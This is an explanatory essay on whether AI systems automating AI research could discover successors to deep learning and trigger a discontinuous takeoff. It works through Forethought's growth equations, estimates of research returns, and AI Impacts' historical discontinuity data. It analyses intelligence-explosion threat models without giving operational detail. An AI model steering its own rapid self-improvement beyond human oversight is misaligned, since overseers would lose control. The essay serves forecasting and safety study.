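# AI-discovered successors to deep learning and the possibility of a discontinuous takeoff

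## The question, and the terms it needs

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. If machines one day take over that research entirely, they might only speed up progress along its current path, improving familiar methods sooner. Or they might find a way of building or teaching AI so much better than the present one that AI abilities gain years' worth of ordinary progress in a single step. Most quantitative forecasts assume the smoother course. They model improvement in algorithms as steady growth, and they include a replacement for deep learning (the family of methods behind today's leading systems), if at all, as part of that growth.

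### How today's systems learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of them or more. A network takes in numbers representing, for example, a passage of text or the pixels of an image, and passes them through a series of layers to produce a prediction. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums.

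A network's parameters start as random values, and a learning algorithm adjusts them. The network makes a prediction from a piece of training data, and the algorithm measures the error and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. A training run repeats this step over an enormous body of data, on thousands of chips at once. Researchers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

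Deep learning is this recipe with many layers and a lot of data. For a large language model, the data is mostly text and the task is to predict the next word. A network that gets good at this picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the next word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the system.

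A network's architecture is the way its layers connect. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, computes for each word how relevant the other words in the passage are and blends in information from them accordingly. Earlier language networks mostly read one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. During training, a Transformer processes every word in a passage at once, which suits chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel.

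As developers made these networks bigger, they noticed that the error falls in a very regular way. A scaling law describes the regularity. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version for language models in 2020, and a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann revised it in 2022. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where L is the prediction error, C the computation that the training run uses, L₀ a floor that no amount of computation removes (text is partly unpredictable), and a and b positive constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Every tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part of the error by the same fraction. If b were 0.1, for instance, ten times the computation would cut it by about 21 per cent.

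A scaling law holds for one recipe, and a different architecture or learning algorithm can change its constants. An improvement that lowers a has the same effect as multiplying computation by a fixed factor, for example by using three times as many chips. An improvement that raises b has the same effect as multiplying computation by a factor that grows with the size of the run.

### More computation and better algorithms

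AI systems improve because developers use more computation (and more data), or because they find better ways of using it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives GPT-3 as the standard example of more computation. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less computation. Between 2012 and 2019, for example, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44.

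Effective compute is the amount of computation used multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. A run of 10^26 FLOP with algorithms twice as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP by last year's standard. The measure is convenient because a forecaster can combine progress in hardware and algorithms into one trend and extrapolate it.

Effective compute works less well as a measure when a new method makes possible something that the old one did badly or not at all. Forethought concedes that nobody knows quite how to score the change from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which came from retraining the model for conversation and giving it a good interface, and judges that new abilities have mattered more than getting old ones with less compute. Part of this difficulty goes away because a developer can use an efficiency gain to build a larger and more capable system. The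 rest remains a problem for assessing successors to deep learning, because effective compute scores a new method by how much computation the old one would have needed to match it. If no affordable amount would have been enough, the discovery has no sensible place on the scale.

### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how long it would last (decades, years or months) and whether progress would be smooth or include sudden jumps. These are separate questions, because progress that doubles every month is extremely fast but may contain no sudden jump, and a large jump could interrupt slow progress.

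The idea that AI might drive its own takeoff goes back at least to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He also guessed that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only about twice as much. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from experience, rather as a child does, but he declined to guess what principles machines would devise for the later ones.

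Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, began his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and recast it as a question about investment: how large is the return on thinking that goes into improving the ability to think? Good assumed a high return when he wrote "unquestionably." But even if a machine can design a slightly better successor, each further improvement might be harder than the last, and the process would then gradually stop.

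*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The paper focuses on the version driven by software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, which is usually called a software intelligence explosion. Building chip factories takes years, but a company can put a better AI system to work on the next round of research almost immediately.

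Researchers use these terms more loosely in conversation. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, who used "takeoff", "singularity", "recursive improvement" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same sense. All but two were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The sample leans towards people interested in the subject, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and some were invited because they had published on self-improving AI.

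This leaves open what the improving systems would discover. Chan and colleagues count "novel paradigms in AI" among the software advances that could contribute to an explosion, along with more efficient training, better synthetic data and better-run research. The examples they cite are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, language models that learned to reason at length before answering through trial and error on problems with checkable answers. That was an important change in how developers train models, but it was still a change within deep learning, because these models are large neural networks with parameters that a learning algorithm adjusts step by step. A successor to deep learning might replace the architecture or the learning algorithm itself, though how much has to change to count as a new paradigm is a separate question.

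Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion have so far mostly left this question open. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observes that recent models measure how efficiently AI systems run and assume that greater efficiency supplies more AI workers. He reads them as describing an "efficiency explosion". He regards them as something of a lower bound, since the same workers could also try to make AI more intelligent. Nobody has modelled such gains in intelligence, which would include an abrupt gain from a new discovery.

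### The argument for a jump, in five premises

The case for a sudden jump, as opposed to fast growth, needs all of the following.

1. Learning methods much better than today's exist.
2. AI researchers can find them.
3. Finding one brings a large gain at once, without a long period of refinement.
4. Developers can realise the gain quickly, on the chips they already have.
5. The gain lands well ahead of the trend that the models extrapolate.

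Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, better methods might not exist. Some computing problems have little room for improvement. Mathematicians have proved a minimum number of comparisons for sorting a list by comparing items, and standard methods come close to it. Forethought reports an analysis of algorithms of all kinds in which close to half of the families saw practically no efficiency gains on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. Nobody has proved a limit for learning like the one for sorting, so the evidence that learning methods have room for improvement has to be indirect. The usual example is that children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the number of words that a language model reads.

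If better methods exist, one reason to expect AI researchers to find them is the number that could work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. That works out to about 20 million researcher-days of work each day, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way. The estimate assumes expert-level systems that need no more computing power to run than today's. By comparison, the leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

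But twenty million researchers who think alike might all refine the same design. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, addresses the worry that automated search will keep improving designs within one approach and miss the change of approach that would matter most. It argues that reasoning models are more likely than human architects to find such changes, and cites AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that found strategies in Go and chess that centuries of human play had missed. These examples are weaker support for automated discovery in general than they look. Go has fixed rules, and determining who won a finished game takes almost no computation. A proposed learning algorithm comes with no list of legal moves, and testing it properly may take a great deal of computation. Small experiments can also mislead. Chan and colleagues note,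 for example, that the Transformer brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

A method that is better in principle can also perform worse than existing methods when it is first discovered. Good was writing about artificial neural networks in 1965, but they did not overtake rival methods in image recognition until about 2012, after decades of work on training techniques, data and hardware. Anyone who expects a large immediate gain has to explain why the next idea would not need that development work, or why AI researchers would finish it in weeks.

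Speed of realisation depends partly on hardware and partly on how long training takes. Today's AI chips are very good at the arithmetic Transformers need, and a method built on different operations might run badly on them. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues mention that one way to shorten the wait is to keep improving a model that is already trained, but this would probably help less with a new architecture, which cannot simply inherit the old network's parameters. Ord uses "generation time" for the length of one full round of AI improving AI, and shows that it limits how explosive growth can become, however large the gain in each round.

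Whether a discovery counts as a discontinuity depends on how it compares with the trend. The trend already includes breakthroughs such as the Transformer, so a new one has to be big by the standards of its time. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months. At that pace, a method ten times as efficient as its predecessor is worth about 20 months of normal progress. Forethought also guesses that fully automating AI research could shorten the doubling time to a month or two, and the same discovery would then be worth only about three to seven months. So the more automated researchers speed up ordinary progress, the larger a discovery has to be to stand out.

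A fast takeoff doesn't require all five premises. Forethought states that its case for a software intelligence explosion needs only ordinary improvements that feed back into the research, not discontinuous jumps. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if full automation arrived, returns to research stayed at the level that past data suggest, and nothing else got in the way. Someone could therefore think that there is nothing much better than deep learning to find and still expect a fast takeoff. A jump could also come without an intelligence explosion before it, if AI systems turn out to be poor at this kind of discovery but a small group of humans finds a much better method.

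## How takeoff models represent algorithmic progress

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that economists use for the growth of technology. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and its central idea is that discoveries get harder to make as they accumulate. Forecasters replace technology with AI software and researchers with AI systems. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, has a version worth going through line by line, because it is short and gives each assumption about future discoveries its own symbol.

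### The law of motion

The model starts at full automation of AI research. Forethought imagines that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Leaving out some constants that only affect the starting speed, the equations are:

rate of change of S = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L = k · S

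- S is the level of AI software. It doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If an improvement makes each researcher cleverer instead, it counts as however many extra copies would have been equally useful.
- R is research input, a mix of cognitive labour L (the thinking that goes into research) and computation for experiments C, which stays constant.
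- α is the weight of labour in that mix, 0.5 in the median case.
- λ captures the waste when many researchers work at once and duplicate each other's efforts. The median is 0.6, and a value of 1 would mean no waste.
- β captures how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better. At the median of 0.25, each doubling of S would cut the growth rate of software by about 16 per cent if research input stayed the same.
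- a and k are constants.

The third equation closes the feedback loop by making labour grow in proportion to software, since better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers.

To see when progress speeds up, divide the first equation by S, which gives the growth rate of software, and then substitute the other two. R contains S^α, because labour is proportional to S, so R^λ contains S^(λα). Everything else is constant, and the result is

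growth rate of S = K · S^(λα−β)

where K stands for all the constants, including C. If λα is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If it is smaller, the growth rate falls. Forethought defines r as the ratio λα/β, so progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1. With the median values, r is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2.

The size of the acceleration also depends on p = λα, which measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra labour. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, this factor is about 0.966, so each doubling takes 3.4 per cent less time than the last, a mild acceleration even though r is comfortably above 1.

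An earlier paper from Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and software efficiency doubles after two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and progress becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months, the third takes four and a half, and progress slows down. The break-even point is when each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last.

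Software progress can be fast even when it is slowing down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

Forethought's model caps how far software can improve on fixed hardware. Forethought guesses, partly from how efficiently people learn, that this ceiling lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated systems. The value of r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. A starting value of 1.2 therefore drops to 1 after one sixth of the distance, just under two of the 11 orders of magnitude in the median case, and progress slows from there.

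These papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the exponent on software after all substitutions, 1 + λ − β, in a simpler model where research needs only labour. For Forethought's median case, the equivalent exponent is 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05, whereas Forethought's r is 1.2. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 under both definitions, but using one r in a formula meant for the other gives the wrong speed. The mistake is easy to miss because the two values are equal when β equals 1.

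Ord also objects to the equation's form. Economists raise software to a power for convenience, and under that assumption any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. If the rate of change were instead proportional to S·log(S), software would still eventually exceed any exponential but never reach infinity. Ord argues more broadly that nobody can determine which kind of curve software is following from returns over a finite stretch of progress.

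### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before any AI system does research alone. If software and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the workforce. Equivalently, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, did this for several fields, using the number of researchers to measure effort. Forethought relies most on Epoch's figure for image recognition, which is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing and similar systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

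According to Chan and colleagues, a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a fizzle.

These figures measure how efficiently developers train a system to a fixed standard while the supply of chips grows. Forethought needs a figure for all software improvements with the supply of chips fixed, so it adjusts these figures in several steps.

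| Adjustment to r | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable, so one doubling of training efficiency counts as about two doublings of S | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and better tools add further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
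| Returns get worse in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

The final 1.2 is close to the 1.4 at the top only because the upward adjustments, which nearly triple r, roughly offset the downward ones. Several of the steps are guesses, so Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 60 per cent. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts it at about 50 per cent for the software loop alone.

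Two estimates of r can also be close yet imply very different speeds. Averaged over the three areas, Ho and Whitfill's figures have λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 in a model without compute. Chan and colleagues used these averages to calculate a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half, which takes about 8.5 doublings of software. With Forethought's median values and no ceiling, the same speed-up would take about 66 doublings, because each doubling speeds up the next much less. The λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, when one would expect some wasted effort. One possible reason is that computation grew along with the workforce, so the estimate of λ includes gains that came from more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this could bias r upward, especially because some improvements help mainly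 at large scale.

Another limit is that Epoch's image-recognition data cover only 2012 to 2022, when the field had already switched to neural networks. An r estimated from those years reflects how quickly people refined deep learning. It is weak evidence of how often a field replaces its basic method, or how much the field gains when it does.

### The same assumption in other models

Davidson had built a much larger model two years earlier, while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The model also covers investment in chips, progress in chip design and the years of partial automation. It has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, according to a summary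 on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the median scenario, going from 20 to 100 per cent takes about three years, and AI far beyond human ability follows within another year.

Like the 2025 model, the report treats better algorithms as a gradual increase in one quantity. It places every AI system on a single scale of effective compute, along which capabilities "increase continuously" with more training computation and more work on algorithms. Davidson put the distance between the 20 per cent system and the 100 per cent system at one to nine orders of magnitude, with the most weight around four. A discovery can move AI along this scale faster, but no small step along it brings a large change in capabilities.

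Davidson did consider the possibility that some new technique emerges over a few months and makes capabilities improve "OOMs faster" (orders of magnitude faster), in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He gave this a little more credence after considering an argument from human evolution, and suggested that one could treat the argument as evidence that the distance between the two systems is very small. Astral Codex Ten objects that a new paradigm might get better results from less computation, and that someone clever enough could find it at any point on the scale, including today. The objection seems right, because a shorter distance would make takeoff quicker but effective compute would still be driving it. The blog concludes, "This is a model about how the current paradigm will proceed".

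Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, instead estimated how long human researchers would need to reach superhuman AI without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. Forethought describes this method as relying less on estimates of r. They estimated a 5-fold speed-up from an AI that is superhuman at coding and a 417-fold speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. Forethought's own model gives only about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario.

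In principle, their method could account for a new paradigm, since the time humans would need could include the time to find one. But AI would then shorten that search by the same factor as all other research. The forecast would still have no single event that moves capabilities years ahead of schedule.

The models also differ in how far labour can make up for scarce computation. In the 2025 equations, enough labour can always compensate for a fixed supply of experiments. In the 2023 report, Davidson set the bottleneck parameter so that the scarcer input holds progress back. This difference greatly affects the speed of a takeoff but not its smoothness, because a bottleneck slows progress without making it discontinuous.

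### What the smooth model predicts

Forethought ran its model many times, drawing each input at random from a range. One input is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once AI systems take over the research. The five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that translate to a speed-up of roughly 10-fold when asked directly, and 28-fold when asked about each source of speed-up separately. The model's equation gives about 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because earlier AI systems may already have made the easy improvements.

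It then measured how much progress each run made in its fastest year. A year of progress means the amount made in one year at the recent overall pace. About half of that came from software and half from more computation, so three years of progress corresponds to six years of software progress.

| Progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
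| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Allowing for the time needed to retrain each new system barely changes these numbers. If automation builds up gradually over the preceding years, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to about 32 per cent, though Forethought also used more favourable values for r and the ceiling in that version.

Forethought concludes that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now, and might be more than 10 times as fast, but will not be 30 times as fast "absent a major paradigm shift". Without such a shift, making 30 years of progress in one year would require software to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude, far more than Forethought's highest estimate of the limit. Forethought considers a paradigm shift the more likely of these two routes to that speed.

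The paper lists its assumption of smooth progress as a limitation. Superhuman AI might discover a radically different way of making progress, or the present paradigm might stop yielding improvements soon after full automation. Forethought accepts that the model therefore understates the chance of both very fast and very slow outcomes. The paper gives no probability for either event, so the 60 and 20 per cent figures are best read as assuming that neither happens.

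### Where a new paradigm would enter the equations

The simplest way to add a discovery is as a sudden jump in S. Take one that multiplies software by 100, which is about 6.6 doublings. Forethought assumes that S has recently doubled every 3 months, so at the pace before full automation the discovery is worth about 20 months. (This is the same size of discovery as the tenfold gain in efficiency in the previous section, because Forethought counts one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of S.)

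After full automation, with Forethought's median inputs, the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days. Doubling times then shrink slowly, to 0.362 months for the second and about 0.33 months for the seventh, with r falling from 1.2 as software approaches a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away. Six doublings take 2.1 months and the remaining fraction of a doubling takes another 0.2, so the smooth path reaches a 100-fold gain in about 2.3 months. A discovery that delivered this gain at once would be equivalent to about 2.3 months of progress, compared with 20 months before full automation.

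This number depends heavily on the initial speed-up. The smooth path takes about nine months with a 2-fold speed-up and about two and a half weeks with a 32-fold one. The ceiling has little effect over so short a period, and without it the number is still about 2.3 months.

The jump also has surprisingly little effect on later progress. In these equations, the pace of progress depends only on the current level of S, so a jump skips part of the curve without changing the shape of the rest. Every later milestone arrives 2.3 months earlier, and progress is at most about a quarter faster right after the jump than right before it.

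A discovery would have to multiply S by about four billion, or training efficiency by about 65,000, to equal a full year of progress at the pace of the first doubling after automation. Even a jump straight to the median ceiling would equal only about 14 months. In this model, a discovery made after full automation can therefore hardly equal many years of progress, unless that progress is measured at the old human pace. A very large jump, if possible at all, would stand out most if it came early, while people still do much of the research.

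A new paradigm could also lower β, if it opened up a field where the easy improvements had not yet been made. Suppose a discovery halved β to 0.125 and left the current pace unchanged. That would raise r to 2.4. The next 100-fold gain would take about 1.8 months instead of 2.3, but by the end of it progress would be twice as fast as at the start. Acceleration would continue until software had covered 58 per cent of the distance to the ceiling, instead of 17 per cent. So a discovery that makes later discoveries easier matters much more in the long run than the 100-fold jump does, although it might go unnoticed on the day it happened.

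It is less obvious how a new paradigm would affect the ceiling, because the ceiling already represents the best that any software could do on the given chips. But Ord points out that progress might level off at the limits of one algorithmic paradigm, since even an optimal neural network may fall far short of what is possible with the same computation. If deep learning levels off early, a successor would raise the practical ceiling. A smooth climb through 11 orders of magnitude may therefore depend on new paradigms arriving in time to sustain it.

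Raising α, the weight of labour, would represent a shift to a paradigm that relies less on experiments. Forethought mentions that a large population of AI researchers with few chips might abandon machine learning for such a paradigm, perhaps one in which they design AI systems explicitly, without training. With α at 0.8 and the other median values unchanged, r would be about 1.9.

None of these changes represents a method that starts out worse than the old one and later overtakes it, as neural networks did in image recognition. Because S is a single number, a method that lowered it would look like a mistake. To represent such a method, a modeller would need at least two curves, one for each paradigm, and a rule for when researchers switch.

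Some discoveries might not be representable as increases in S. Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years, and accepts that this could be too cautious if someone finds an architecture that scales better. No fixed multiple of S could represent such an architecture, because its advantage would grow with the size of the training run. The assumption could also be too generous. Ord doubts that today's architectures and training methods would succeed at tasks with no clear way to check the answers, even with unlimited computation. If he is right, a method that did succeed at them would be worth more than any increase in S.

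## What counts as a new paradigm and as a discontinuity

A model that represents AI software as a single number does not distinguish a more efficient way of training the same network from an entirely new way of learning. People also use the terms loosely, calling almost any large improvement in AI a paradigm shift and almost any fast progress discontinuous.

### Paradigms inside and outside deep learning

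In AI, a paradigm is a shared way of building systems, including an architecture, a learning algorithm and a source of data. A new paradigm replaces at least one of these at the core, so a larger network or a version of attention that uses less memory doesn't qualify. Deciding whether a change is at the core takes judgement, because every year's models differ from the previous year's in many details.

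The term "paradigm" comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, Kuhn used it narrowly for research that later scientists treat as a model, such as Ptolemy's calculations of planetary positions. He also used it for everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments and values. Scientists normally solve puzzles within the paradigm and ignore results that don't fit, until enough of these pile up to cause a crisis and a rival takes over. Kuhn thought there was no common measure for comparing old theories with new ones. He also thought a revolution can lose some of the old explanations, although a worthy successor keeps most of its predecessor's power to solve problems. The AI sense is weaker, because a new method can replace an old one without a crisis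 and researchers can usually run both on the same test.

A new paradigm can stay inside deep learning. The Transformer replaced the architecture of earlier language networks, but developers still trained it by adjusting weights step by step to reduce an error. A paradigm leaves deep learning if it does without the layered network of weights, for example by having AI researchers write an intelligent program explicitly, without training. A layered network with a completely different learning rule is a borderline case. The distinction matters because a method close to deep learning can reuse its chips, software and perhaps trained networks. It doesn't determine the size of the gain, since a radical method might be only slightly better.

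### What a new method can change

In the scaling law L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b), a constant-factor reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss lowers a. Takeoff models can represent this reduction as a one-off increase in software efficiency.

A better scaling curve has a higher b. Suppose b is 0.1 for the old method and 0.12 for the new one, and they perform equally well at 10^21 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, the old method would need ten times as much computation to match the new one. At 10^19 FLOP, it would need only 40 per cent as much. A researcher who tested both methods only on small runs would reject the one that performs better at large scale.

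A new ability is one that the old method would not have produced with any amount of computation. A network that can read only the last hundred words can't use a fact from two hundred words back, however long developers train it. Giving it access to the earlier text lowers the floor L₀. It is hard to prove that a method could never produce an ability, since nobody can train a network with unlimited computation. The usual evidence is that performance levels off well below what people manage, but this could also happen because the next improvement needs far more computation. For forecasting, an ability that would need 10^40 FLOP is about as far out of reach as an impossible one.

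### Measuring a discontinuity

AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies to help forecast AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far beyond what the past trend would predict, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 today, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a field that stagnates for a century and then catches up to its old trend all at once shows no discontinuity.

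AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is more than 100 years. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it.

These thresholds are too high for AI software. If efficiency doubles every six months, ten years of progress is a factor of about a million and a hundred years is a factor of about 10^60. Even a jump straight to Forethought's median estimate of the ceiling for software would equal only about nine years of progress at the pace before full automation, so it wouldn't count as a moderate discontinuity. It makes more sense to call an AI advance a discontinuity if it delivers many years of progress at the previous rate, and to state how many.

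Fast progress doesn't have to be discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from an online forum on AI risk, gives the example of world economic output, which over 10,000 years roughly follows a single curve that keeps getting steeper. The industrial revolution looks like an explosion only on a scale of millennia. The essay defines AI progress as discontinuous if its level jumps or its rate suddenly changes, while AI Impacts' measure counts only jumps in level. Using "discontinuous" only for jumps in level is clearer, since a sudden change in rate takes time to raise capabilities and leaves people some time to notice it.

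People also disagree about what jumps in a discontinuity. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, says he expects some new systems to come online with much steeper improvement curves than existing ones. This, rather than a leap in a system's ability during training, is his main claim. He points out that AlphaZero's learning curve had no large jumps, but that its developers had rebuilt AlphaGo's architecture instead of just training it for longer. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one. A smooth training run can produce such a system, so the two views are compatible.

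### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts did not pick its technologies at random. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a bounty, and then looked for historical data on related measures. It dropped or postponed many for lack of data.

The group ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. It found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the trends, and at least one of a hundred years or more in 15. Many of these discontinuities came from sparse or noisy data. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these discontinuities, which on average accounted for 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend.

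The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was one of the ten events and was worth 351 years of progress in the speed of delivering a military payload. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces the jump to a threshold in range. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aircraft, at about 30 miles per hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903. Intercontinental missiles later caused a jump of about 500 years in a similar way. Someone who had plotted both speed and range could have predicted these jumps.

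Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a closer parallel to a new paradigm. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. This was surprising given the theory, but not far above the trend. The next year, a related material reached more than 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record's rate of increase went from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. The first material in the new class was therefore only modestly better than earlier ones, and the larger gains came from exploring the class.

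Grace noticed the same association elsewhere. Of the fifteen trends with a sharp change in growth rate, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a discontinuity is a warning that faster progress may follow.

The 32 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often an average technology jumps. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so it treats its frequencies as rough upper bounds. However, it studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps in them. Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The results also depend on which curve the researchers extrapolate. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic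 one. Similarly, an AI discovery made while progress was already accelerating would look like a much smaller jump when measured against the accelerating curve than against the old one.

Only two of the trends come from AI, and neither contains a ten-year discontinuity. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped deep learning displace rival methods, was only a few years ahead of its trend. This is weak evidence either way, because that trend covered only two years of earlier contest results, but it suggests that a new paradigm can transform a field without a jump of decades in the measure researchers track.

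### Nuclear weapons and the cost of an ability

In AI Impacts' data, measures of a single product feature, such as ship size, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A single feature can jump because someone prioritizes it over everything else. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was a huge ship that never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case of a jump in ability without a matching jump in economic value. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but finds no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. In 2014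 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. An additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average was $111,000 once development was spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. These numbers are rough for reasons such as the price of an extra bomb coming from an anecdote and the price of TNT leaving out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts puts a much later American plan at about $400 per ton, so nuclear weapons may have become cheap only after decades of development.

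An AI system could similarly gain a remarkable ability at a price few users would pay. Paul Christiano, a leading advocate of the view that takeoff will be gradual, expects AI that raises economic growth to, say, 50 per cent a year to exist before AI that raises it to 100 per cent, probably with a gap of years. Because his forecast is about economic growth, a jump in an expensive ability need not contradict it.

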